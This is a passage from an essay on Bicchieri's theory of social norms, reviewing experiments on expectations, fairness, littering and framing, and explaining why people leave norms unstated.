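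The result also depends on measuring normative expectations well. In Bicchieri and Xiao's method, participants first say which action they personally think is most appropriate. The researchers don't pay them for these answers, since there is nothing to check them against. Participants then guess what the others answered, and the researchers pay them for accuracy. In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) examine how social desirability bias threatens this method. If people give respectable answers instead of honest ones in the first step, an accurate guess in the second reflects a belief about what others will say, which may differ from what they think. That belief may be more useful for predicting reproach, but it could be badly misleading about what a group really approves of.

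Other experiments confirm that opinions about what dictators should do can change how much dictators give when nothing contradicts those opinions. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a 2015 experiment in which Arthur Schram and Gary Charness gave dictators advice from a group of people with no stake in the game. The advice revealed only what these people thought dictators ought to do, and it affected what the dictators chose.

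Information about people's opinions can be more robust than information about their conduct. Bicchieri and Dimant report a trust game in which an investor sends money to a trustee. The experimenter triples the money, and the trustee decides how much to return. Some trustees heard that most earlier trustees had returned at least half, and others heard that most participants thought trustees should. When returning half was expensive, combining the information about conduct with a weak penalty reduced what trustees gave back. Bicchieri and Dimant suggest that trustees told themselves the message described people for whom returning half was cheap, an excuse unavailable to trustees who heard about opinions.

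### Evidence from homes, hotels and surgeries

Field trials often find that telling people how others behave changes what they do, but the trials are less good at showing why. In a 2008 study cited by Bicchieri and Dimant, Noah Goldstein and colleagues told hotel guests that most other guests reused their towels. Many guests then reused theirs, whereas an appeal to save water had no effect. In another study, Paul Ferraro and colleagues found that comparing households' water use with their neighbors' reduced consumption much more than messages saying that wasting water is wrong.

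Neither comparison tests a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense. An appeal to save water gives guests a moral reason to reuse their towels, but it doesn't indicate whether other guests think people ought to do so. These trials show that information about what other people do can work better than a moral appeal, but they don't compare the effects of beliefs about what others do with those of beliefs about what others approve of.

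In a 2007 study of household electricity use, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told homeowners how their consumption compared with the neighborhood average. Those who had used more than average cut down, but those who had used less began to use more. When the researchers added a smiling face for low users and a frowning one for high users, the high users still cut down and the low users stayed low. The faces showed that someone approved or disapproved, but presumably that was the researchers, so homeowners could have responded without forming any belief about what their neighbors thought.

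Bicchieri and Dimant consider it unsettled how well normative messages work. They cite a water conservation study in which such messages worked, and a littering experiment by Cialdini and colleagues in which a message against littering influenced people more than the litter already on the ground. The littering result is the reverse of Bicchieri and Xiao's, and the difference may depend on which information people have in mind when they act.

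Field trials have a further weakness as tests of conditional preferences, because people may treat what others do as evidence about what is best. A household that hears how much electricity its neighbors use may conclude that it has been wasting money, even though the price hasn't changed. In a British trial by Michael Hallsworth and colleagues, doctors who learned that they prescribed more antibiotics than 80 per cent of doctors in their area then prescribed fewer. Some may have wanted to do as their colleagues did, but others may have concluded from the comparison that they had been practicing poor medicine.

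### Fair offers when the responder can't check

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In *Behaving as Expected*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2010) let proposers split the money equally ($5 each), keep $8 and offer $2, or choose Coin, which picked one of those two divisions at random. Most participants, in both roles, believed that a majority considered both the equal split and Coin fair. Coin is more profitable for the proposer than the equal split, since it brings $6.50 on average if the responder accepts either result.

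Each participant played under three conditions that differed in what the responder knew:

- *Full information:* everyone knew about Coin, and the responder could see whether the proposer had chosen it.
- *Private information:* the responder didn't know that Coin existed, and the proposer knew this.
- *Limited information:* everyone knew about Coin, but a responder who was offered $2 couldn't tell whether the proposer or the coin had decided.

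Proposers chose Coin most often under full information. Under private information, they chose the equal split considerably more often than Coin. Under limited information, they most often chose $8 for themselves. Bicchieri and Sontuoso conclude that proposers followed whichever fairness rule favored them most when everyone could see it, and evaded the norm when nobody could detect it.

The risk of rejection probably varied, even though the money available was the same throughout. A responder may accept $2 if they know a coin produced the offer, but reject the same $2 if the proposer chose it. We can calculate what each option is worth to a proposer who cares only about money if we invent rejection rates and assume that responders always accept $5.

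| Condition | Chance that the responder rejects $2 | Equal split | $8 for the proposer | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% if chosen, 20% if from the coin | $5.00 | $4.00 | $5.70 |
| Private | 50% | $5.00 | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Limited | 30% | $5.00 | $5.60 | $5.30 |

In each condition, proposers favored the most profitable option. The exact rates don't matter much. When responders can't tell whether the proposer made a choice or used the coin, the value of Coin is halfway between the values of the other two options, so a selfish proposer never has a reason to prefer it to both. Coin can be the best option only under full information.

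The experiment therefore shows that proposers adjust to what responders will consider fair, but not that proposers care about fairness themselves. Their behavior still fits Bicchieri's definition, which covers people who conform out of fear. To test whether any proposers were doing more than avoiding rejection, researchers could repeat the three conditions with a recipient who has to accept. If proposers still chose Coin more often when the recipient could see it, they couldn't be doing so for fear of losing the money, though they might want to look fair.

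*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* reports a similar result from a bargaining experiment between buyers and sellers. Buyers who valued the goods highly made lower offers when sellers didn't know that value. They said they believed these sellers would accept, and the sellers did. Sellers were also more willing to accept an unfair division from a buyer who hadn't known it was unfair.

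### Why trustworthiness may be a norm and trusting may not

Bicchieri, Xiao and Muldoon (2011), in *Trustworthiness is a social norm, but trusting is not*, described a trust game to paid survey participants and asked about punishing an investor who sends nothing and a trustee who returns nothing. Participants expected that most people wouldn't punish the investor, but most believed that most people would punish the trustee. Both results held whether the trustee was a stranger or a friend. *Drivers of trust and trustworthiness* (2018) used the same survey and also found a strong belief that most people would punish untrustworthy behavior.

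The harm each choice does may explain the difference. A trustee who keeps everything leaves the investor worse off than if the investor had kept the money. An investor who keeps the money deprives the trustee of a possible gain, but people may see this as ordinary caution.

The conclusion about trusting is less secure than the one about trustworthiness. Under Bicchieri's definition, a group could have a norm of trusting even if nobody expects anyone to enforce it, and questions about punishment would not detect it. Macko and Malawski (2021), in *Is trusting a norm?*, object that people can also punish someone by ostracism, that is, by refusing to deal with them again. A person who would never pay to have a distrustful investor fined might still avoid that investor in future.

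How often people punish unfairness also depends on whether they can respond in other ways. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a 2013 experiment in which Chavez and Bicchieri let third parties add to or deduct from the earnings of people who had played an ultimatum game. The third parties tended to compensate the victims of unfair offers instead of punishing the offenders, but they were willing to punish when they couldn't compensate. A researcher who had counted only punishments when both options were available would have underestimated how much the third parties objected to unfairness.

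What counts as trustworthy also depends on the circumstances. In a 2010 experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri, most trustees returned some money when both players had started with equal amounts, but most returned nothing when the investor had started with twice as much and returning money would have increased the inequality. Investors correctly expected this. Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier later asked uninvolved people to judge, and those people sided with the trustees. The starting amounts changed the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expectations. But the results suggest that someone who infers "always repay trust" from the first situation will wrongly condemn trustees in the second.

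### Conditional preferences, learning or obedience

Of these studies, Bicchieri and Xiao's comes closest to testing conditional preferences, because it changed expectations while keeping payoffs fixed and ruling out retaliation. But the dictators may have changed their giving for other reasons.

Participants may have been learning what is right. Someone who has never played a dictator game may not know what a decent gift is, and may treat earlier choices as advice. Their own normative belief then changes, and the preference that follows from it might no longer depend on what others do. The result when the messages conflicted counts somewhat against this explanation, since people who want to know what is right would presumably pay attention to what others think is right. But they might reasonably trust what others do with their own money more than what others say.

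Xiao and Bicchieri (2012), in *Words or deeds?*, later let dictators choose what information to see. Most looked at free information before deciding, and they were equally likely to choose information about conduct or about opinions. More than 80 per cent wouldn't pay even a very small amount for either. Few of them, then, can have been anxious to learn the right answer, and some may have preferred not to know it. The finding also limits what can be concluded from the 2009 result, because people outside the laboratory may never look for the information that the experimenters supplied.

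The dictators may instead have been trying to please the experimenter, since being told that most people were generous can sound like a hint to be generous. This doesn't easily explain why they followed the message about what others did when the messages conflicted, unless they thought the experimenter cared more about that message. The concern is more serious for the groups that received only one message.

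A better design would ask every dictator to choose a gift for several combinations of conduct and opinion, before learning which one was true of an earlier session. The true combination would then determine which choice counted. The explanations predict different patterns for an individual dictator:

| What drives the gift | Most gave, few think one ought to | Few gave, most think one ought to | Most gave, most think one ought to |
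|---|---|---|---|
| A social norm | Low | Low | High |
| Imitation | High | Low | High |
| Learning what is right | Middling | Middling | High |

To detect these patterns, researchers would need to look at each person's choices separately, because a mixture of imitators and people who follow only opinion would also produce middling average gifts in the first two columns. They should also ask each dictator, both before and after presenting the information, what he or she thinks is right. If gifts change while these views stay the same, learning is an unlikely explanation.

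No single combination would stand out as the one the experimenter wanted, but a list of cases might encourage people to vary their answers. To guard against this, the experimenter could have people in a second group draw one true statement at random from several, so that they knew it hadn't been picked for them. If both groups responded the same way to the same information, obedience would be an unlikely main cause.

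These distinctions affect what an observer can infer from conduct. Suppose that 40 per cent of dictators give only if they hold both expectations, 20 per cent always give and 40 per cent never do. An observer initially puts the probability that a particular dictator holds both expectations at 50 per cent, whichever type she is. If she does hold both, the chance that she gives is 60 per cent, and if she doesn't, it is 20 per cent. Seeing her give therefore raises the observer's probability to 60/(60 + 20), or 75 per cent. In a population where 30 per cent always give and the rest never do, a gift is equally likely either way, so the observer should stay at 50 per cent. Similarly, the office newcomer who sees a colleague stay late to catch the seven o'clock train gets no evidence about the colleague's expectations.

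This calculation assumes that a person's type and expectations are unrelated, which is often false. In modified dictator games, Rey-Biel and a co-author (2013) found that selfish people were more prone than others to a false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that others are like oneself. Their choices were also the most stable, whether or not they learned what others had chosen. When a selfish person keeps the money, an observer can reasonably guess that the person expects others to keep it too, but correcting that expectation would probably not make the person give.

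## How a situation brings a norm to mind

Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule for a type of situation. Context matters in her theory because it affects which type of situation people think they are in, and so which norm, if any, they think of. For example, two people dividing a cake may be guests at a birthday or partners closing down a bakery, and different rules apply in each case.

Bicchieri argues that a norm affects conduct only when something in the situation draws attention to it. This answers a sceptical argument that norms don't explain behaviour, since people follow a norm on some occasions and ignore it on others, although it is in place both times. Suppose a man sincerely condemns corruption and lives where bribery is illegal but common. We can't predict from his convictions alone whether he will bribe an official. We would predict better if we also knew which cues he will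 encounter when he has to decide.

### Two routes to a decision

In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri describes two ways of deciding how to behave. On the deliberational route, a person gathers information, considers the possible results of each option and how likely they are, and picks the best action. This takes time and effort, and people often do it badly. On the heuristic route, a person follows a rule stored in memory, such as a habit, a role or a norm, without reassessing the situation.

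A woman walks into a pharmacy and sees several people standing one behind another, facing a counter. The scene resembles queues she has stood in before, so she treats it as a queue, a step psychologists call categorisation. This brings to mind a script, a stored picture of how such an event goes and who does what. In this script, people join at the back, move up and get served in turn. The script also brings to mind the norm against pushing in and the expectations that support it. She expects the others to wait their turn, and she believes they think she should do the same. She goes to the back of the line, probably without consciously thinking any of this.

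Bicchieri calls the matching of new situations to remembered ones a conjecture. She thinks it takes a split second and happens outside awareness. The woman at the pharmacy may notice her expectations only when someone cuts in line.

People are more likely to deliberate when they will have to answer for the choice, when its consequences are serious and lasting, or when they have the time and knowledge to think it over. They also deliberate when they are tempted to break a norm. If the woman's parking meter is about to run out, she may well consider what the others would say if she went straight to the counter, but she has already recognised the queue by then. People can deliberate about whether to follow a norm once it has come to mind, but they can easily overlook a norm they haven't thought of, even when they deliberate.

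A cue that works on one group may not work on another. *The Rules We Live By* mentions posters along the Italian coast that ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, whereas Swedish appeals speak of "our" environment. The writers seem to have guessed that Italians would look after something of their own and Swedes something they shared, but the wording isn't evidence that either appeal works.

### Scripts and what they supply

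A schema is stored knowledge about a kind of person, role, object or event. A script is a schema for an event. The best-known script comes from *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding* (1977), by the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson. It sets out what someone has to know to follow a simple story about a restaurant. If we read that a woman ordered soup, paid and went home, we assume she ate the soup, though the story doesn't mention it.

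The same knowledge tells a diner what to expect in a restaurant they have never visited:

| Scene | What the diner expects to happen | What the diner believes others think one ought to do | Does anyone state the "ought"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | Someone will offer a table | Not sit down uninvited with strangers | No |
| Ordering | A waiter will come and ask | Order a meal, not just tap water | Occasionally, on a sign |
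| Eating | The food will come before the bill | Wait until everyone at the table has their food | No |
| Paying | The bill will match the menu | Pay before leaving and, in some countries, tip | The law requires payment; the tip often goes unmentioned |
| Leaving | The staff will clear the table | Not linger if others are waiting | Rarely |

The second column contains empirical expectations and the third normative ones. A diner would be puzzled to get the bill before the food, but indignant if a neighbour reached over and took a potato. Many of these expectations also depend on a person's role. The waiter is allowed to interrupt the conversation to ask about dessert, unlike a stranger from the next table, but isn't allowed to sit down.

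Scripts help explain how people can have empirical expectations about strangers. The diner has never watched these particular customers, but has watched others in similar places and assumes that these will behave the same way. The assumption fails in a different type of place. In a canteen where people clear their own trays, a visitor who follows the restaurant script will leave a dirty tray behind and offend people without knowing why. A script also supplies only expectations, so we can't tell from it whether the diner would still wait for the others' food if nobody else waited. We would need to know that to call waiting a social norm.

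Bicchieri and McNally (2018) argue in *Shrieking Sirens* that the expectations behind a norm are always grounded in particular scripts and schemata. They also hold that schemata form a network, so bringing one to mind makes related ones easier to recall, which psychologists call spreading activation. If they are right, a campaign that gives people new information about their neighbours may fail if it leaves the old schema unchanged. One of their cases is female genital cutting in Sudan, where the usual word for an uncut girl was an insult. Campaigners promoted another word, *saleema*, meaning whole or intact, to change how people saw uncut girls as well as what they believed others were doing.

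### Litter and attention

The littering experiments in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) are the standard evidence that a norm has to come to mind before it affects conduct. In the first, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital garage where the researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with rubbish. On the way, each person passed a member of the research team, who either dropped a handbill or walked by. Each person then found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. There was no bin, so they could either take it with them or drop it.

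The percentages are of people who dropped their own handbill:

| | Team member walked by | Team member dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 14% | 6% |
| Littered floor | 32% | 54% |

The researchers had predicted this pattern. They reasoned that seeing someone litter makes people look at the floor, and that the floor shows what most people do there. Seeing one person litter on a clean floor should therefore make others less likely to litter. It should make them more likely to litter if people simply imitate others, or if they spare a clean floor because they don't want to be the first to spoil it, since someone else now has. The state of the floor mattered significantly more when the team member had littered, but neither the drop from 14 to 6 per cent nor the rise from 32 to 54 was statistically significant by itself.

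Two further experiments tested whether people litter less when a single piece of litter lies in an otherwise clean place. At an amusement park, 358 visitors received a handbill just before they turned on to a path with between 0 and 16 handbills already on the ground. Littering fell from 18 per cent on the clean path to 10 per cent with one handbill, then rose to about 40 per cent with the most litter, but again the initial fall wasn't significant. The third experiment took place in a women's dormitory and used a more conspicuous piece of litter, the end of a hollowed-out watermelon. Of the residents who found a flier in their mailbox, 10.7 per cent dropped it when the floor was clean, 3.6 per cent when only the watermelon was there, and 26.7 per cent when there was litter everywhere. This time the initial fall was significant, although few people littered in either condition, about 7 out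 of 193 with the watermelon and 16 out of 149 on the clean floor.

The fourth experiment was prompted by a windy day during the garage study, when the rubbish blew into a neat line against a wall and almost nobody littered after seeing the team member do it. The researchers suspected that people thought someone had swept up, so they tested this on 127 new visitors, with the rubbish either scattered or swept into piles. When the team member dropped a handbill, littering rose from 33 to 45 per cent among scattered rubbish and fell from 29 to 18 per cent beside the piles. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between them was. The piles showed both that people littered there and that somebody disapproved, and drawing attention to them seems to have made visitors respond more to the disapproval.

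In a fifth experiment, people found handbills on their cars, each with one of several messages. They littered least when the message asked them not to litter, and they littered more the further its subject was from littering, as spreading activation would predict.

Later results support part of this. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000), from the original team, ran three more experiments with 552 adults and found that people complied with the norm against littering only when something had focused their attention on norms. The same three researchers reported in 1993 that drawing attention to disapproval reduced littering in clean and dirty places alike, while drawing attention to what others did had a much less general effect. When Bergquist and colleagues (2021) repeated the littering study, the state of the surroundings again affected how much people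 littered, but a single piece of litter could be enough to make people litter more, whereas the original account predicts that they would litter less. Clean surroundings don't always reduce littering, either. A 1977 study found that people added less litter to a dirty picnic area than to a clean one, and the 1993 team found no effect of cleanliness in a library car park.

I am therefore much more confident that attention to disapproval reduces littering than that one piece of litter protects a clean floor. None of these studies tests the whole heuristic route, because the researchers watched what people did with a piece of paper and inferred from that what had come to mind.

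### The same game under two names

A name can also be a cue. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played under a name that suggested the stock market and half under one that suggested a community. At Stanford the names were the Wall Street Game and the Community Game, and the payoffs were the same under both.

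Before the 48 Stanford men played, Liberman and colleagues asked the men's dormitory advisers to predict who would cooperate. The predictions didn't distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected. Roughly two-thirds of players cooperated when the game was called the Community Game, and one-third when it was called the Wall Street Game, a far bigger difference than the people making predictions had expected. It appeared in the first round, before anyone could react to the other player's moves. The name also affected the Israeli players.

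Bicchieri's utility function can account for this even if the players want the same things in both games. In the earlier example, a player with a norm sensitivity of 2 cooperates only if they think the other player is more than about 71 per cent likely to cooperate. If they put that likelihood at 60 per cent when the game is called "Wall Street" and 80 per cent when it is called "Community", they will defect in the first and cooperate in the second.

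A later experiment supports this reading. In *Social Framing Effects* (2012), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues again found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game. The difference disappeared when only one of the two players chose their own move, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should have done so in those versions too. They concluded that the name affects what players believe about each other rather than what they prefer.

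This supports the part of the theory that concerns empirical expectations. The support is less clear for the idea that a cue brings a whole norm to mind, including a sense of what others think one ought to do. If it did, we might expect someone who has just seen the other player cooperate to feel more obliged to return the favour in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game. Perhaps people feel equally obliged under either name, or perhaps the name never brought an obligation to mind.

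### When several norms fit

Suppose a firm has €9,000 to divide among three employees. Ana has worked there for two years and supports three children. Ben has been there for six years and Carla for ten, and each supports only themselves. Three familiar rules give very different results:

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €3,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| In proportion to years of service | €1,000 | €3,000 | €5,000 |
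| In proportion to the number of people each supports, themselves included | €6,000 | €1,500 | €1,500 |

All three employees may know all three rules and think each fair in its place. If the manager calls the money a loyalty bonus, years of service will seem the obvious basis for dividing it. If it is a hardship fund, the obvious basis will be need. If the three won it in a raffle, they will probably split it equally. Bicchieri says that she wouldn't even ask for pay in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. So Ana needs both to think of a rule that fits and to expect the others to think of the same one, but people tend to think first of the rule that favours them.

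This is one reason why a person can seem inconsistent. Carla may insist on seniority when the firm hands out bonuses, split a taxi fare equally that evening, and give most to the neediest family after a flood. If she sees these as different types of situation, she has followed her conditional preferences throughout, and an observer who expected her to hold one principle of fairness would be wrong to conclude that she had none. She would be more seriously inconsistent if a trivial cue led her to classify the same situation differently from one day to the next, and the experiments with names suggest that people may do that too.

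Sometimes one description of a situation is more specific than another. Dignum (2018), in *Interactions as Social Practices*, proposes a formal rule for software agents that act in social settings. If two contexts apply and one can hold only when the other does, the agent should go by the narrower one. An American having dinner in Tokyo is in a restaurant, but also in a Japanese restaurant, where people don't normally tip. Under this rule the visitor shouldn't tip, but one who doesn't know about the narrower context will see a menu, a waiter and a bill, and will leave a tip as at home.

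The rule doesn't settle the case of the €9,000. A payment can reward loyalty or relieve hardship without doing the other, so neither context is a narrower version of the other. The same is true of a dinner in Tokyo where the host and all the guests are American. Dignum's formalism allows for a function that selects the more salient of two contexts, but in cases like these someone still has to specify which context it selects.

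### Explaining every outcome

One objection is that this explanation is too flexible. If someone drops a handbill in a dirty garage, we can say that the rubbish activated a norm of littering, and if they take it home, that the rubbish activated the norm against littering. If the explanation fits both outcomes equally well, neither supports it. Bicchieri's answer to the sceptics is then too easy, because whenever people ignore a norm, she can say that nothing had brought it to mind.

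The effect of a single piece of litter failed to replicate, and a defender of the original account might be tempted to say that the litter made people think "people litter here" instead of drawing their attention to how clean the place was. That may be true, but the original prediction relied on the opposite reading, and nobody can tell which reading is right without a separate measure of what people noticed.

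To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify the cue, the norm and the direction of the effect before they see what people do. Cialdini and colleagues did this in the garage, where their prediction also differed from those of rival explanations. Their work with swept litter is a good example of how to handle a surprising result. They thought of the explanation afterwards, but then tested it on new people.

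Measuring the intermediate steps would be better still. Bicchieri and McNally recommend finding out which features people consider typical of a category, to learn what a schema contains and how widely a population shares it. Researchers could do this with one group and use the answers to predict which cues will make a second group see a payment as a bonus or as hardship relief. They could then show a third group the same cues and ask what they expect others to do and to approve of. If a cue changed how people divided the money but not how they classified it or what they expected of one another, the heuristic route would not explain that cue's effect.

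Someone trying to infer a norm faces the same problem as the researchers, usually with less control over the cues. Suppose a newcomer to an office team has watched people stay late for ten evenings. Then, at half past five on a Friday, the head of the team brings in a cake. If the others regard this as a party, the newcomer can have a slice and go home at six. If they regard it as an ordinary working evening with cake, leaving at six means leaving before the head. The newcomer has to work out which of the two the others think it is before using the previous ten evenings to decide what to do.

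## Why expectations and values go unsaid

The newcomer has to infer whether Friday's cake counts as a party, and whether anyone minds people leaving before the head, because nobody has said. People leave such things unsaid for at least seven reasons, and an observer who doesn't know which one applies can easily misread the silence. *The Rules We Live By* does not list these reasons. Bicchieri discusses at some length how people can be unaware of their own expectations, and the consequences of dissent. She mentions omitted courtesies, exceptions and vague rules while making other points. Philosophers of language and linguists provide the explanations based on shared knowledge and politeness.

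### People don't notice their own expectations

People may hold the beliefs behind a norm without being aware of them. In Bicchieri's example, a habitual truth-teller imagines a world of liars and discovers that his own honesty depends on other people's. Before that, he could have told a newcomer that people there tell the truth, but he couldn't have explained this dependence, which the newcomer would need to know about to call the rule a social norm.

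Sometimes people can't readily state the rules they follow. Few of us could say how close we stand to a colleague and how close to a stranger. According to *The Rules We Live By*, we seldom notice such rules until someone stands too close or talks too loudly, and then we may feel angry or even frightened.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students break unnoticed rules on purpose, a method now known as the breaching experiment. He presented this work in *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (1964). Scambler's *Sociological Theorists* recounts one of the more notorious cases, in which students spent between 15 minutes and an hour behaving like lodgers in their own homes, being cautious, formal and especially polite. Most families were not amused. Things returned to normal once the students explained themselves, but Quality Research International's *Researching the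 Real World* quotes one sister's cold reply: "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know."

The students' behavior would not have offended anyone in a boarding house. Presumably no parent had ever told them not to treat the family like strangers, and the rule became visible only when they broke it. The experiment is weaker evidence about what kind of rule it was, because the families may have thought the students owed them some warmth, or may simply have been alarmed by a sudden, unexplained change.

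People can also be wrong about why they follow a rule. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices, and explain those choices with theories about what would plausibly cause them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

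Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on emergencies, which Nisbett and Wilson also discuss, is closer to norms. The more bystanders there were, the less likely each was to help, yet people insisted that the others had not influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to a new group, those people also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. Nisbett and Wilson argue that both groups drew on the same mistaken theory of what influences people.

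This evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge when people chose between homes to rent or films to watch. Participants made 100 choices and then reported how much weight they had given each of nine features. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films, and participants were more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects to the usual reading of the stocking study, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.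 On that view, the shoppers may have known how they were comparing the stockings and been unaware only of what had influenced the comparison.

Someone trying to infer a norm, though, needs to know what swayed the decision. In 2008, Jessica Nolan and colleagues reported a survey in which Californians rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least important of several reasons for saving energy. Yet their beliefs about their neighbours were a better predictor of how much energy they said they saved than any of the other reasons. So a colleague who tells the newcomer "I stay because there's work to finish" may be sincere but mistaken about the reason.

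Asking how the colleague felt about it in the past may not help either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who thought they had freely chosen to write them tended to move towards the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported the new opinion. Someone who hated the long evenings in their first year could come to accept them and then sincerely say that they had never minded.

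### Everyone is supposed to know already

In 1967 lectures, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating and interpret one another on that basis. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. How much they need to say depends on the common ground, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described as what the participants take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. Stating a rule that is already part of the common ground gives the participants no new information.

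Stating an expectation that people already share can also mislead them. A guest whose host says "please don't take the spoons" will wonder whether the host suspects them of stealing. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as is needed and no more. Grice was less sure of the second part, since too much information might only waste time, but he noticed that listeners may look for a special point in the extra information. If someone reminded a colleague of ten years that people stay at the office until the boss leaves, the colleague would ask what they had done wrong.

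Much of the silence around scripts, such as the one for a restaurant, comes from the assumption that everyone already knows the rules. No sign forbids diners to eat from a neighbour's plate. The assumption works well among people who share the knowledge but fails with newcomers, because members forget that they once had to learn the rules themselves. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton demonstrated a similar failure by asking people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, predicted that listeners would recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. Knowing a norm is different from knowing a tune, but office staff may similarly overestimate how much a new colleague can pick up from the sight of occupied desks.

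Bicchieri also points out that people who live abroad can look up the law but have to learn by trial and error whom they may touch while talking. She doesn't explain why the locals never tell them. Grice's maxim suggests that the locals don't realize there is anything to tell.

### Nobody remarks on compliance

People don't thank each other for queuing. When nearly everyone follows a rule, following it reveals very little about a person, so people don't comment on it. *The Rules We Live By* quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who wrote that greeting an acquaintance in the street proves no esteem, but "failure to do so conclusively proves the opposite".

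Bayes' rule shows that he was partly right. Suppose that 95 per cent of a man's acquaintances respect him and 5 per cent despise him. Those who respect him greet him 99 per cent of the time and fail only when they don't see him. Those who despise him still greet him 90 per cent of the time, because it is the custom. A greeting then lowers the probability that a particular acquaintance despises him from 5 per cent to about 4.6 per cent, while a missed greeting raises it to about 34 per cent. A missed greeting is therefore much better evidence than a greeting, but "conclusively" is too strong, because on these figures the acquaintance is still more likely to have failed to see him than to despise him.

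A far more serious case is Chinese footbinding, which Bicchieri takes from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Once the practice had become a sign of gentility and a condition for marriage, a family that left its daughters' feet unbound would have appeared to show a dangerous disregard for custom. Because binding was expected, neighbours could learn almost nothing from it about what the parents felt.

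An observer may not hear an unstated rule mentioned until somebody breaks it. Even then, people may react only with a cool look, which doesn't identify the rule.

### Saying it would offend, or spoil the practice

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in their theory of politeness (1978, revised in 1987), start from two wishes that they attribute to everyone. People want others to approve of them, and they want others not to impede them. Telling someone what they ought to do offends against the second wish and often against the first. Brown and Levinson estimate how serious such an act is with a simple sum:

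W = D + P + R

People speak less directly as the social distance between speaker and hearer grows, as the hearer has more power over the speaker, and as their culture treats the act as a greater imposition. They first soften what they say, then resort to hints they could deny, and finally say nothing.

We can rate D, P and R in the office example from 1 to 5, using invented numbers. When a colleague of equal rank tells the newcomer to stay late, D might be 2, P 1 and R 2, for a total of 5. If the newcomer complained to the head about keeping everyone there, D might be 3, P 5 and R 4, for a total of 12. The colleague might risk a hint, such as remarking that the head usually leaves at about ten to seven, but the newcomer would probably keep quiet.

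Brown and Levinson drew their examples mainly from English, from Tzeltal in Mexico and from Tamil in India. Experiments have supported part of the theory. In 1992, for example, Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang found that American and Korean participants worded their requests more politely when the hearer was more powerful. Such experiments show that people soften their words, but requests that people never make are harder to study. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto objected in 1988 that Japanese speakers worry less about being impeded than about acknowledging their place in relation to others. If she is right, the subjects people avoid will differ between cultures, and a visitor can't work them out from the formula alone.

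Stating an expectation can offend people, and with some practices it would also end the practice. Researchers have built a test for language models on the Persian custom of taarof, in which a taxi driver may say that the ride is free, although both people know that the passenger should insist on paying. If the driver added "but of course you have to pay", he would withdraw the courtesy. A passenger who thanks him and leaves without paying has missed the norm, despite understanding his words. Similarly, if someone gives a birthday present and mentions that they expect one of equal value in March, the present becomes a loan.

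### Dissent is costly

People can also keep quiet about their opinion of a rule that everyone knows. *The Rules We Live By* gives two examples of people who obey norms only because they fear punishment: Corsican men who follow norms of revenge and Arab women who observe sexual mores. They may find these norms oppressive, but whoever speaks or rebels first risks severe punishment. Bicchieri compares speaking out to the risky cooperative choice in a social dilemma and calls freedom from a bad norm a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped bring it about.

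Suppose all eight people in the office would value a free evening at 10 points. A single complaint to the head would certainly succeed, but the person making it would lose 15 points. The group would gain 80 points in total, but anyone who complained would end up 5 points worse off, so each of them waits for someone else to do it. If two people shared the loss equally, each would come out 2.5 points ahead. But to find a partner, somebody first has to admit to a colleague that they object, which can also be risky.

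Bicchieri connects this silence with pluralistic ignorance, in which each person mistakes the others' conformity for conviction. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants conformed about a third of the time when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. They gave the wrong answer only about a quarter as often when one other person answered correctly. The difference an ally made suggests that participants weren't all simply reporting what they saw, though some did doubt their own eyes and so weren't hiding an opinion.

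People also misjudge others' values in this way when those values don't oppose a norm. *The Rules We Live By* reports that people who are willing to give blood for nothing typically expect others to give it only for a sufficient reward. Bicchieri uses this as an example of mistaken expectations and doesn't claim that the donors conceal their motives. But an observer who asked these donors what other people care about would hear that people are more selfish than they are.

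### No list could cover every case

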